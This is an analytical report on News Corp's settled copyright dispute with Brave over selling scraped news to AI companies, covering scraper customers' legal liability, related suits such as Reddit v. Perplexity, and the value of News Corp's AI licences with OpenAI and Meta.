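The pause is evidence about Thomson's claim that AI companies can't do without News Corp. According to figures News Corp cited, Brave's revenue rose from an estimated $26 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $100 million in 2025, which News Corp attributed to sales of publishers' content to AI companies. Yet in February 2026, after almost a year of apparently not crawling News Corp's sites, Brave reported "exponential growth" in its API business and said it supplied most of the ten leading language models with live search data. Its customers evidently found the product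 worth buying without direct access to The Wall Street Journal's site. According to News Corp, though, Brave went on delivering other journalism, including text from The New York Times and The Washington Post.

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings asked for up to $150,000 per infringement and an order to stop the copying. They also wanted Brave to destroy any index it could not show was free of their articles. Brave's search page and API both depend on the index, so losing it could have harmed the company more than the damages.

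### Brave's defence

Brave Software's central argument was that nobody can run a search engine without copying pages. It called indexing something "which all search engine operators must do to exist", and said that if its indexing infringed copyright, so did Google's. It argued that all four fair use factors favoured it because it used articles for a new purpose, most of them were factual, it showed only what a query required, and its links sent readers to the publishers.

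News Corp replied that it had never objected to lawful search, and that nobody had attacked the traditional search engine Brave was defending. But in the 2025 letter, its lawyers had objected to Brave's copying articles into an index without permission and had told Brave to stop visiting News Corp's sites altogether. In their counterclaims, News Corp's subsidiaries also treated each copy made for the API as a separate infringement. Brave therefore had some reason to think its search engine was at risk. But a court could have ruled against the long excerpts and left the index alone, much as the Second Circuit did with TVEyes's clips and its search function.

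Brave also stressed that it had less than 1% of the search market after more than ten years of research and development, and warned that only Google and Microsoft could afford to compete if search engines had to pay publishers. This deserves some weight as a policy argument, because building an index is already expensive and licences would add to the cost. It has less force as a legal defence, because a company's size doesn't change how much of an article it copies. The 1% figure also refers to searches by people, while the counterclaims were about sales to AI companies. Brave says it supplies most of the leading AI models and is the only search index behind some of them.

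Finally, Brave accused News Corp of copyright misuse. Under this doctrine, courts can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control things that copyright does not cover. Brave said News Corp was demanding payment for fair use and for "News Corp content" in general, including facts, which nobody owns. It added that News Corp was a partner of Google, and suggested that bullying a small rival out of the market would benefit Google.

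Much of this depended on winning the fair use argument first. If Brave's copying was fair use, Brave had a complete defence to the copyright claims anyway, and if it wasn't, asking for payment would usually be an ordinary use of copyright. The point about unprotected facts didn't depend on fair use, but it was an objection to the wording of a demand letter, and the later counterclaims were limited to registered copyrights. Brave showed that News Corp had a business relationship with Google, but gave no evidence that Google had any part in the dispute. Rupert Murdoch has accused Google of stealing his companies' content and has at times argued for breaking it up, as Tani notes, so he is unlikely to want to protect its market share.

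### The facts a court never established

Brave's own records would have shown how much of an article a typical customer received, which could have settled much of the fair use question. Fifty words and a link look like an ordinary search result, while 250 words from an 800-word article look more like Meltwater's product, which took between 4.5% and 61% of the Associated Press stories at issue.

A court would also have needed to know what Brave's customers did with the text. If chatbots gave brief answers and many users followed the links, Brave could plausibly have argued that it was sending readers to News Corp. In the Meltwater case, hardly anyone clicked through, which helped persuade the judge that the service was not really a search engine. If customers stored the text to train models, Brave would have had a separate problem, because it had defended the API as a way to answer questions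 with current information.

News Corp would also have had to show that Brave's sales replaced licences. In the Ninth Circuit's 2007 case, the owner of the pictures was selling small versions for mobile phones and complained that Google was giving such versions away. The court treated the harm as hypothetical because nobody had shown that people were downloading Google's versions to their phones. News Corp's market was better established, but it would have been helped considerably by evidence such as an email from an AI company breaking off talks because Brave was cheaper.

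The case ended less than seven months after it began. News Corp's British and Australian companies, which Brave had also sued, were still asking the judge to remove them from it.

### From "content crooks" to a joint filing

On the day of the counterclaims, Thomson called Brave's people "content crooks and brand brigands" and accused them of "illicitly fencing our journalists' work". He attacked Brave again on the August earnings call. His lawyers were more guarded, limiting most of their specific allegations about News Corp's text to the period before March 2025 and stating many of them "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims a party believes but cannot yet prove.

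On 2 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave over AI* that The New York Times, the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel had sued Brave. On 2 December, Brave and News Corp told the court that they had agreed to dismiss all their claims and counterclaims with prejudice. The court closed their case the next day, according to 久遠 (2026) in *ニューズ・コープとBrave、AI向け記事収集めぐる著作権訴訟を取り下げ*, a report for a Japanese media trade site.

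A dismissal with prejudice has much the same effect between the parties as a final judgment, even though no judge has weighed the evidence. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings cannot sue Brave again over the copying alleged in their counterclaims, and Brave cannot ask again for the declarations it wanted. Neither side has admitted anything. The dismissal does not bind other publishers or settle whether Brave's customers may use the text they buy.

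The dismissal generally doesn't cover future conduct either. If Brave began crawling The Wall Street Journal's site again in 2027, Dow Jones could normally sue over the new copies unless it had agreed not to. The companies had been arguing about an ongoing business, so it would be odd for them to give up their claims about the past without settling whether Brave could keep copying. This is one reason to suspect they also signed a private agreement.

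Other signs also suggest a settlement. Each company gave up a claim it had thought worth taking to court, and they did so together. Bloomberg Law's *Washington Star Drops Suit Against NOTUS After Winning Ban* (2026), about an unrelated trademark case, notes that a voluntary dismissal with prejudice "may indicate a settlement". The Chinese financial site 中财网 called the outcome a settlement in its headline, *新闻集团与Brave达成AI新闻抓取版权和解* (2026).

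If there was a settlement, Brave might have paid for its past copying, bought a licence or promised to keep News Corp's sites out of its index. Or both sides might have decided that the case was not worth its cost. A licence is plausible because News Corp had spent nearly a year trying to license its articles to Brave. But Thomson likes to announce deals, so his silence is slight evidence against a large one.

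Brave would have good reason to insist on secrecy in any case, because the four newspapers suing it could cite any known payment to News Corp as evidence of a market for such licences. 久遠 reported on 7 December that the companies had not disclosed whether money or a licence was involved, and that neither had immediately answered TheWrap's request for comment. News Corp's accounts may not reveal the answer either, because they don't show AI licences separately.

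## Can the customers of a scraper be sued?

A publisher can sue a company in the United States for using articles it bought from a scraper, and may win. The result depends on what the customer did with the text and, for some claims, on what it knew. The articles are not stolen goods in the ordinary legal sense, and merely having them is not an offence. Thomson had told investors that companies like Brave's customers had bought stolen goods, "knowingly or unknowingly", but those customers were never parties to News Corp's case with Brave.

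### Bootleg Elvis records

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) explains why the comparison with theft is mistaken. Paul Dowling, an Elvis Presley collector, sold records of unreleased Presley performances by post without paying the songs' owners. A trial court convicted him of copyright infringement and of violating the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing they were "stolen, converted or taken by fraud".

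The government argued that the discs counted as stolen because they carried songs Dowling had no right to sell, though it did not accuse him of stealing the discs themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and threw out the stolen-property convictions. The majority held that somebody must at some point have physically taken the goods. It wrote that an infringer does not take control of a copyright, "nor does he wholly deprive its owner of its use".

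The majority also worried about what else the government's theory would allow. A few weeks earlier, the Court had ruled that The Nation, a political magazine, infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. The government's lawyers conceded that their theory would also let them prosecute the magazine if it shipped enough copies across state lines.

Dowling was still an infringer, and he had not appealed his convictions for infringement. The ruling also interpreted a criminal statute, whereas News Corp would bring a civil claim. But the difference between theft and infringement matters to a customer. Somebody who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith generally has to give it back, because the thief didn't own it. Copyright gives the owner control over certain acts. Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, lists five in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability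 in Copyright Law* (2026): reproducing a work, adapting it, distributing it, performing it publicly and displaying it publicly. Possession is not among them, so somebody who buys a pirated paperback and reads it does not infringe copyright.

An AI company is in a worse position than the commuter, because software can't read a text without copying it. Suppose a chatbot company pays for a search API, and one of its users asks about the invented Calder Bridge. The API returns 250 words from the newspaper's 800-word article. The chatbot shows the user two paragraphs of it, 120 words in all, unchanged and with a link. The newspaper has licensed neither company.

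### Direct infringement

The newspaper's simplest claim is that the chatbot company infringed its copyright directly. The newspaper would have to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the company did one of the five acts with a protected part of the article. It would not have to prove that the company knew it was infringing. In *Dowling*, the Supreme Court quoted the statute's definition of an infringer, "Anyone who violates any of the exclusive rights of the copyright owner", which has no exception for innocent mistakes. Thomson was therefore right that customers who "unknowingly" bought scraped articles can be liable, if they copied or displayed them.

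The chatbot company probably did both. Its servers stored the 250 words, and showing 120 of them probably counts as public display, because anyone can ask the chatbot the same question. The company might argue that it kept the text only briefly. In the 2008 cable television case that Perplexity relies on, the Second Circuit held that data kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as a copy. That argument fails if the company keeps logs of what its model received, as Perplexity does.

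Statutory damages are normally at least $750 per work, but a court can award as little as $200 if the company had no reason to suspect that it was infringing. Wilful infringement raises the maximum. Thomson's warning could have some legal effect here, because a company that ignores a warning looks more like a wilful infringer. A private letter listing particular articles would be much better evidence of wilfulness than a remark on an earnings call.

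### Paying someone else to infringe

News Corp might also argue that a customer is responsible for the scraper's copying. Secondary liability, which is responsibility for another person's infringement, has two main forms. Contributory liability concerns people who help or encourage an infringement. Vicarious liability concerns people who have the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it.

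Until 2026, the federal appeals courts held people contributorily liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Under that rule, a publisher could have built a plausible case against a customer that kept paying Brave after the publisher told it that Brave was copying its articles. On 25 March 2026, a little over four months before Thomson's threat, the Supreme Court made such a case much harder to build in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

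Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox, and seven justices joined an opinion by Clarence Thomas that sharply narrowed the rule on contributory liability. As Ochoa explains, a company that sells a service is now contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to use the service to infringe; knowing that they do so is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use.

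That test concerns sellers, and the chatbot company is a buyer. A court would have to decide how to apply the test to buyers, but Thomas wrote that the Court was "loath to expand such liability", which makes it harder for a publisher to win with a new theory. Inducement looks like the publisher's best argument. A customer that asked a scraper to get behind The Wall Street Journal's paywall might have induced the copying that followed. The chatbot company in the example only paid for searches of the whole web, and the scraper had copied the bridge article before the user asked about it. If the company didn't know about the copying, it can hardly have intended it.

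Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms. They would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a person knew. Under their approach, which is not the law, a customer that kept buying particular articles after a specific warning would face a greater risk of liability.

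*Cox* left vicarious liability undecided. To bring that claim against Thomson's unknowing customers, News Corp would not have to prove knowledge, but it would have to prove control. The chatbot company has no say in which sites the scraper visits. A very large customer whose contract let it exclude sites might have enough control, although News Corp would still have to connect the customer's profits to the infringement. An appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

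### Getting past a barrier

Section 1201 of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A publisher has to show that such a measure protected its work with the copyright owner's authority, and that the defendant avoided, bypassed or disabled it without that authority. Courts disagree about whether the publisher must also connect the bypass to copyright infringement. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total can be large when software makes millions of requests. In 2001 the Second Circuit ruled that people may not bypass a barrier merely because they plan to make fair use of the work behind it.

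A robots.txt file tells scrapers which pages to avoid but doesn't block them. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, the first such ruling in an AI copyright case according to Sookman (2025). A paywall, or a test that blocks automated visitors, is much more likely to count as a barrier under section 1201.

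In the example, section 1201 helps the newspaper only if the scraper bypassed something of that kind. Even then, the scraper did the bypassing, and the chatbot company only received the text. The same 2001 ruling held that the statute covers breaking through a digital wall, not using the material afterwards. Perplexity has made this argument in the closest case so far to the one Thomson threatened.

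### Reddit's case against Perplexity

Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100 million daily users, licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three data-scraping businesses, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in Manhattan. It alleged that the scrapers had collected its users' posts from Google's search results by getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. Reddit (2025) told the court that SerpApi advertised Perplexity as a client, and that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

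Reddit also published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and its contents later appeared in Perplexity's product. That is good evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit material from Google's results, but it doesn't show who bypassed SearchGuard to get it.

Perplexity (2026) told the court that it was at the end of a long chain: users wrote posts, Reddit published them, Google indexed them, the scrapers copied Google's results, and Perplexity received the copies. It argued that section 1201 has no secondary liability, so buying the results could not break the law. Reddit had first alleged that Perplexity "purchased" SerpApi's services but later alleged that it "used" SerpApi's tools, a change Perplexity called a "find and replace".

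On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue. Reddit had alleged that Perplexity set the parameters for SerpApi's tool and ran the searches itself. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that Perplexity could plausibly be a direct circumventor if this was true. Section 1201 has separate bans on supplying the tools for a bypass and on using them, so both the supplier and the customer can be liable.

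Engelmayer also let a claim of civil conspiracy continue under New York law. According to RightsTech's *Reddit keeps its strange DMCA fight over Google search results alive* (2026), SerpApi allegedly provided a product for getting around Google's controls, and Perplexity paid for it. A conspiracy claim needs an underlying wrong, in this case the alleged breach of section 1201, and an agreement to commit it. The Copyright Act generally overrides state-law claims that are really about copying, and Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition for that reason. The conspiracy claim was different because it concerned an agreement to bypass a barrier.

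This ruling is the most useful to Thomson because it lets a publisher sue a scraper's paying customer along with the scraper. But it is only an early ruling, and another court had dismissed Google's own section 1201 claims against SerpApi. Engelmayer distinguished that case because Reddit had described the restrictions in its licences, which made it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect its posts. A publisher would not have to prove such authorisation if the scraper had defeated the publisher's own paywall.

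The ruling may not apply to an ordinary customer of Brave, however. Reddit alleges that Perplexity sent a query and SerpApi then defeated SearchGuard to answer it. Brave's crawlers copy pages in advance, and a customer's query searches only Brave's own index. Because the customer's searches don't trigger a bypass, a publisher would probably have to rely on a conspiracy claim. It would then need evidence that the customer knew about a bypass and agreed to it. News Corp would also have had to identify a barrier that Brave bypassed. Its subsidiaries accused Brave of disguising its crawlers, but their two counterclaims were for copyright infringement and didn't rely on section 1201.

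### Naming the buyers and suing the seller

By contrast, the newspapers that sued Brave on 2 November 2026 did not sue the five customers named in their complaints. The New York Times filed one complaint, and the Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel filed another. Stanciuc reported that both name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. Steven Lieberman, the lawyer for the Daily News, Tribune and Sentinel, still used the same image as Thomson: "Buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate."

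Those three papers call Brave both a "burglar" and an "AI 'fence'" in their complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Times, Daily News, Chicago Tribune and Orlando Sentinel Sue Brave* (2026). They accuse Brave of direct, contributory and vicarious infringement, of breaking section 1201 and of unjust enrichment. The unjust enrichment claim may meet the same objection as Reddit's. Brave replies that it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026).

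The contributory and vicarious claims matter to the customers because Brave can't be secondarily liable unless somebody else infringed. That could be the AI companies or people using Brave's browser, which has a setting that Brave promotes as a way to "Bypass Paywalls". A court might therefore find that an AI company outside the case infringed copyright. The finding would not bind that company, but it would encourage other publishers to sue.

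The customers were probably left out for practical reasons. An order against Brave would cut off all five at once. A newspaper can't see from outside what text Brave delivered to whom, but by suing Brave it can demand the records and decide later whom else to sue. The Copyright Act allows three years to bring those claims.

The customers also use the text differently, so each would have its own fair use defence. In a 2023 blog post quoted in the three papers' complaint, Brave stated that Anthropic had used the API to train its Claude 2 model. Training a model raises different questions from showing an article in an answer. Adding five well-funded AI companies as defendants would make the case slower and more expensive, and a good defence from one of them might also help Brave.

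AI companies are also the most likely buyers of licences. Naming them lets the newspapers argue that Brave took business from them, without starting a dispute with the companies that might provide it. It also puts the customers on notice. The Times and the Tribune were already suing Perplexity. In that case, The New York Times (2025) complains of articles taken from "third-party platforms" as well as from its own site, and that claim might already cover text bought from Brave.

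### What a customer would argue

A customer facing a direct infringement claim would plead fair use. A court would look at the customer's own use of the text, so it could rule against Brave for selling 250 words and still excuse a company that used them to produce a one-sentence answer. In the bridge example, the chatbot company could say that it answered a question, used 15% of a factual article and linked to the rest. The newspaper would reply that the two paragraphs contained everything the reader wanted. The ruling on Ford's memoirs shows that even a short extract can fall outside fair use, although it mattered that the memoirs were unpublished.

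The company would be much safer if the chatbot had said only that the bridge would close on 1 March for five months. Nobody owns those facts, so the newspaper could sue only over the copy on the company's servers, and the harm from that copy would be harder to prove.

A bank that used the API only for its own staff could not assume that this was fair use. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied articles from a research journal for their files. One reason was that publishers had a working system for licensing such copies. News Corp already sells business information to banks, so it could make a similar argument.

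The customer might also point to its contract. The usage rights that Brave advertised would not help much, because Brave didn't own the articles. A more useful term would be an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover the customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues over the product. The publisher could still sue, and the customer would owe just as much, but it could recover the money from the supplier, often only up to a limit set in the contract. An indemnity is also worth no more than the supplier can pay, and Brave's revenue of roughly $100 million a year wouldn't cover much if several AI companies lost big copyright cases at once.

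### The threat after the Brave case

By early December 2026 News Corp had not publicly sued any company for buying its articles from a scraper. The closest case is the ongoing lawsuit by two News Corp companies against Perplexity, which has been a customer of Brave. But they sued four months before News Corp first wrote to Brave, and their complaint is about articles that Perplexity's own crawlers allegedly took.

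The dismissal of the Brave case doesn't formally protect Brave's customers, because a customer that infringed copyright by copying or displaying an article would be liable for its own actions. But if News Corp and Brave signed a private settlement, it may well cover the customers. Brave would have wanted that, since customers might demand their money back from Brave if News Corp sued them. A licence could also make Brave's future deliveries lawful, and if Brave paid for its past copying, News Corp could not collect twice for the same loss.

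In its 2025 suit, Brave asked the court to declare that chatbots using its API did not infringe, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software v. News Corp* (2025). No judge ruled on the request, so the customers went without that protection too.

News Corp has lost its easiest way of finding out what each customer received. It asked Brave for this information in its February 2025 letter, and the lawsuit would have let it demand the records. Now it would have to sue a customer first and then subpoena Brave for the records. The three-year limit for bringing claims is also running. News Corp believed that Brave stopped crawling its sites in about March 2025, so claims over articles delivered before then may be too late by March 2028, although many courts count the three years only from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it.

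## The licences with OpenAI and Meta, and the deals promised

News Corp announced large AI licences with OpenAI in May 2024 and with Meta in March 2026. Press reports suggest the two are together worth roughly $100 million a year, which is about 1.1% of News Corp's revenue but could be about 6% of its main measure of profit. In August 2026 Thomson told investors that more deals were coming, but reports of the company's November results and annual meeting mention no new deals.

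### What OpenAI bought

News Corp and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement on 22 May 2024, in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). It covers current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch, Investor's Business Daily and the New York Post, as well as The Times, The Sunday Times and The Sun in Britain, and The Australian, news.com.au and the main city tabloids in Australia. It excludes News Corp's other businesses, including HarperCollins, which has separately licensed some of its books for AI.

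OpenAI may display the articles "in response to user questions" and use them "to enhance its products". The permission to display clearly covers grounding. The second phrase is much vaguer and could mean training models, or only improving and testing the search feature. The companies avoided the word "training". OpenAI's access to the archives suggests that training may be included, since old articles are as useful as new ones for teaching a model how language works, but old articles also help to answer questions about the past.

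When the licence ends, OpenAI could stop displaying News Corp's articles the same day, but it could not easily remove what a model had already learned from them. A publisher that allows training can't fully take back what it sells, so it should want a higher price for it.

The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the OpenAI deal was worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in cash and partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. Neither company published the price. The credits are worth their face value only if News Corp would otherwise have spent the same money with OpenAI. If the five years run from the announcement, the deal would end in May 2029.

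The announcement also leaves open whether OpenAI must link to every article it uses, and whether News Corp gave up the right to sue over articles OpenAI had copied before May 2024. Giving up that right could account for much of the price. News Corp promised to share "journalistic expertise" with OpenAI but did not explain what that involved.

### What Meta bought

Meta's licence is worth up to $50 million a year and lets it use News Corp's content in its AI products, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). That wording could cover training, grounding or both. The figures for both licences are about $50 million a year, but OpenAI's is a minimum ("more than") and Meta's is a maximum ("up to"). Meta might pay less if, for example, part of the fee depends on how much content it uses.

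On a call in May 2026, Thomson described the Meta deal as more than "purely transactional". He also gave a reason to expect such payments to continue, saying that AI engines "need constant updates to remain relevant, otherwise, they are merely retrospective", as TheWrap reported. This is a good argument for grounding deals, because a company that wants current news has to keep paying for it, but a weaker one for training deals, where the buyer may need the archive only once.

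Meta has stopped paying News Corp before. In 2021 it agreed to pay for Australian news on Facebook for three years, shortly after Australia passed a law that could force large platforms into arbitration with publishers. In March 2024 it announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. Meta had decided that it could do without the articles, whose quality had not declined, and risk the consequences.

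### The licences in the accounts

In its August results, News Corp included content licensing in "circulation and subscription revenues", along with newspaper sales, digital subscriptions and Dow Jones's data services for businesses. Its annual filing, *Appendix 4E* (2026), describes licensing to AI companies as part of its strategy. But the filing's table of revenue and profit by division has no line for licensing, so an outsider has to start from press reports to estimate the income.

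If OpenAI's $250 million is spread evenly over five years, it comes to $50 million a year. Adding Meta's maximum of $50 million a year gives $100 million, or 1.1% of News Corp's fiscal 2026 revenue of $9,028 million. Nearly all of the $100 million may be profit, since the articles already exist. If so, it would equal about 6% of the year's Total Segment EBITDA of $1,627 million.

These percentages are for a full year of both licences, but the Meta deal was in place for at most about four months of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June. Four months at Meta's maximum rate would be about $17 million, bringing the total for both licences to $67 million, or 0.7% of revenue and 4% of EBITDA. The true figure could be lower if Meta paid less than the maximum or if much of OpenAI's payment came as credits, and higher if OpenAI paid more in the early years. None of these figures subtracts the cost of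 the lawsuits or includes smaller licences such as Bloomberg's.

The sum matters more to shareholders than the 1.1% figure alone would indicate, because the licences might supply about 12% of News Corp's adjusted earnings. Assuming tax at 25%, $100 million becomes $75 million, or about 14 cents for each of the company's 541 million shares, compared with adjusted earnings of $1.18 a share for the year. Before tax, the $100 million would equal about an eighth of the combined EBITDA of Dow Jones and News Media, the two divisions that publish the articles.

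Judging by the quarterly figures, Meta may have begun paying. In the three months to June 2026, circulation and subscription revenue at Dow Jones rose by $35 million. Its risk and energy services account for about $13 million of that, leaving about $22 million for licences, digital subscriptions and everything else. News Corp listed content licensing first among the reasons for that quarter's increase, but last among the reasons for the full year's. Meta's maximum fee would be $12.5 million a quarter, shared between two divisions, which is well below the $22 million. This doesn't prove that Meta is paying the maximum, because another customer could account for the increase.

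Further deals would noticeably raise Dow Jones's earnings. On the August call, Thomson reminded investors that Dow Jones sees a path to $1 billion of EBITDA, according to AllMind's transcript. It earned $663 million in fiscal 2026. One more licence at $50 million a year would close about 15% of the gap if all the money went to Dow Jones.

### Pricing something that might be free

An AI company that is sure its copying is fair use has no legal reason to pay for permission, but most are not sure either way. Part of any licence fee they pay is therefore to avoid the risk of losing in court.

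Suppose an AI company has copied a publisher's articles and wants to use them for five more years. If the publisher sues, the company will have to pay $200 million if it loses and nothing if it wins. Each side would spend $15 million on lawyers, and both think the publisher has a 40% chance of winning.

The AI company's expected cost of refusing a licence is $95 million, which is 40% of $200 million in damages ($80 million) plus $15 million in legal costs. The publisher's expected gain from suing is $65 million, which is the same $80 million minus its own $15 million in legal costs. Any fee between $65 million and $95 million leaves both better off than a trial. At $80 million, the company would pay $16 million a year. In general, the fee lies between *pD* − *L* and *pD* + *L*, where *p* is the publisher's chance of winning, *D* is the damages and *L* is each side's legal costs.

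A change in the publisher's chances moves the whole range:

| Publisher's chance of winning | Least the publisher would accept ($ million) | Most the AI company would pay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 35 |
| 40% | 65 | 95 |
| 60% | 105 | 135 |

This is why suing some companies can help News Corp sell licences to others. A good ruling against Perplexity would raise the estimate of *p* at every other AI company, including those News Corp has never sued. The licences also help the lawsuits, because they are evidence on the fourth fair use factor. If the licences with OpenAI and Meta raised the publisher's chance in the example from 40% to 45%, both ends of the range would rise by $10 million.

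The same mechanism can work against News Corp. A ruling that grounded answers are fair use would lower the price for every buyer at once, and would do the most damage just before a licence came up for renewal. A publisher with a lot of licence income therefore has a reason to settle a case it might lose before judgment. This may be partly why the Brave case ended, although News Corp has given no reason.

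The example assumes that both sides agree about the odds. If the AI company puts the publisher's chance of winning at 20%, it will pay no more than $55 million. If the publisher puts it at 60%, it will accept no less than $105 million. No fee satisfies both, so they go to court. News Corp's dispute with Perplexity may be like this, since both companies say they are confident of their legal positions.

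The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI, then settled by signing a licensing agreement with it, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google, as Tobitt reports. Anthropic long had no news licences. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the company made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press (AP), in November 2026, after relying for years on fair use for training. Ehsan adds that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may pay more than its expected loss in court, because investors dislike the risk of a very large loss.

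Besides protection from legal risk, a licence can give the buyer paywalled articles in a convenient format within minutes of publication. If this service is worth $20 million to the AI company in the example, the company would pay up to $115 million for a licence at a 40% risk, and up to $20 million even if courts had declared all the copying legal.

Thomson presents the licences as proof that AI companies need News Corp's journalism. They are some evidence of that, but nobody outside the deals can tell how much of the $100 million pays for good articles and how much pays to avoid lawsuits. Two OpenAI deals in India suggest that quality and readership don't fully explain the price. Tobitt cites estimates of about $5 million a year for the publisher of The Times of India and $3 million for the Indian Express Group. These are the country's two largest newspaper groups, yet their fees are a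 tenth or less of News Corp's. American copyright law, with its high statutory damages, probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI also earns less from each user in India, and News Corp's business reporting may be worth more to the highest-paying customers.

### The deals promised in August

Three months after the August call, News Corp reported quarterly revenue of $2.28 billion, up 6%, and segment EBITDA of $403 million, up 19%. Editor and Publisher's *News Corp revenue rises, with growth across most segments* attributes the growth to Dow Jones, HarperCollins and the property websites, and mentions no new AI licence.

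No such deal came up at the annual shareholder meeting either, according to Walen (2026), in *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump*. Lachlan Murdoch, who chairs the company, said that it intended to work with businesses that respect its content. Thomson repeated the "woo and sue" slogan. Around 20 November The Times of London, which News Corp owns, published an article about its parent's demand for a share from the "AI giants" (listed by White, 2026, in *Pay Us for Our Content*). The article would probably have been different if News Corp had just signed deals with several of those companies.

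Thomson's earlier promises took longer than four months to come true. In a November 2023 statement that TipRanks reproduced, he told investors that the company was in "advanced discussions" that he expected to bring "significant revenue". The OpenAI deal followed a little over six months later. The wider Bloomberg agreement and the Meta licence came six and seven months after his similar statement of August 2025. At that pace, a deal promised in August 2026 would arrive in February or March 2027. Two earlier cases are limited evidence, but they are enough to make it too soon to call the promise broken.

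News Corp may also have signed deals that it has not announced. The single-industry agreements that Thomson mentioned in August may be too small to publicise, and if Brave took a licence, neither company has disclosed it.

Other publishers signed deals that autumn, so AI companies were still buying while News Corp's deals were delayed. Tobitt lists Google's agreements with CNN and Reach, a large British newspaper group, and Microsoft's agreement with Nine Entertainment, a competitor of News Corp in Australia. White lists a report that Google had secretly agreed to pay €40 million to Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher. News Corp may be holding out for a higher price, which would be sensible if it expects to win against Perplexity.

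Anthropic's choice is less encouraging for Thomson. The AP is a news agency, so its ordinary business is supplying text for other organisations to republish. An AI company that mainly needs reliable, current facts might decide that an agency is enough and do without The Wall Street Journal. If enough companies do that, News Corp will have to rely more on what an agency lacks, such as News Corp's investigations, opinion writers and business data.

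### Who gains from the licences

Small publishers have gained much less from this market than large ones. The bargaining example shows why. A local newspaper with a 40% chance of winning $5 million would expect $2 million from a lawsuit, far less than the $15 million in legal costs. An AI company knows this and can ignore the threat, so the newspaper may have no way of charging for its report on the bridge closure, even if it published first.

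More than 30 American local newspaper businesses, with 400 titles among them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copying, according to Tobitt. Suing together means they can share one set of lawyers and claim for far more articles. Publishers are also trying to cooperate on licences. The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined a coalition called SPUR on 12 October 2026. It has more than 80 members in over 20 countries and is developing standards for tracking how AI companies use articles and for supporting licences, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

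Thomson's answer is that OpenAI and Meta have set a benchmark. A court that accepts News Corp's licences as evidence of a market may accept them in a small publisher's case too. But a benchmark with secret terms is of limited use in a negotiation. A local newspaper doesn't know what OpenAI pays per article, or whether the payment covers training, so it can't ask for the same terms.

The fees may also not make up for the loss of readers who get their news from a chatbot instead of visiting the newspaper. Advertising made up 16% of News Corp's revenue in fiscal 2025, according to PPC Land's account of the November 2025 results, which would be about $1.35 billion. A fall of a little over 7% in that advertising would cancel $100 million of licence income, before counting any lost subscriptions. News Corp can reply that its most valuable newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, has not suffered such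 losses so far. The Journal's digital subscriptions averaged 4.66 million in the quarter to September 2026, up from 4.46 million the quarter before, according to Editor and Publisher. But those readers pay for the Journal directly, and free titles that depend on advertising are more exposed.

The licence could also make the fall in readers worse. If ChatGPT gives better answers because it can use the Journal's articles, some people will have less reason to subscribe to the Journal. But a chatbot without News Corp's articles could still answer many of the same questions from other newspapers. A publisher that refuses a licence on its own therefore usually gives up the fee and keeps only some of the readers it would have lost. News Corp would have to lose a lot of subscribers because of the licence before refusing it became the better choice.

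The deals also raise a question about the editorial independence of The Wall Street Journal, which reports on OpenAI and Meta while both companies pay its owner tens of millions of dollars a year. The Journal discloses the OpenAI partnership in its articles about the company and has continued to publish unfavourable stories about it. In August 2024, less than three months after the licence, it reported that OpenAI had developed a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT and had not released it.

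That is decent evidence against the crudest fear, that OpenAI bought favourable coverage. It can't rule out subtler effects, such as an editor at a weaker title dropping a story before anyone outside hears of it. Newspapers have had the same problem with advertisers for well over a century. A licence differs because one customer pays a large sum for several years and then decides whether to renew, and the editors may know roughly when that decision is due.

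### How The New York Times has played it

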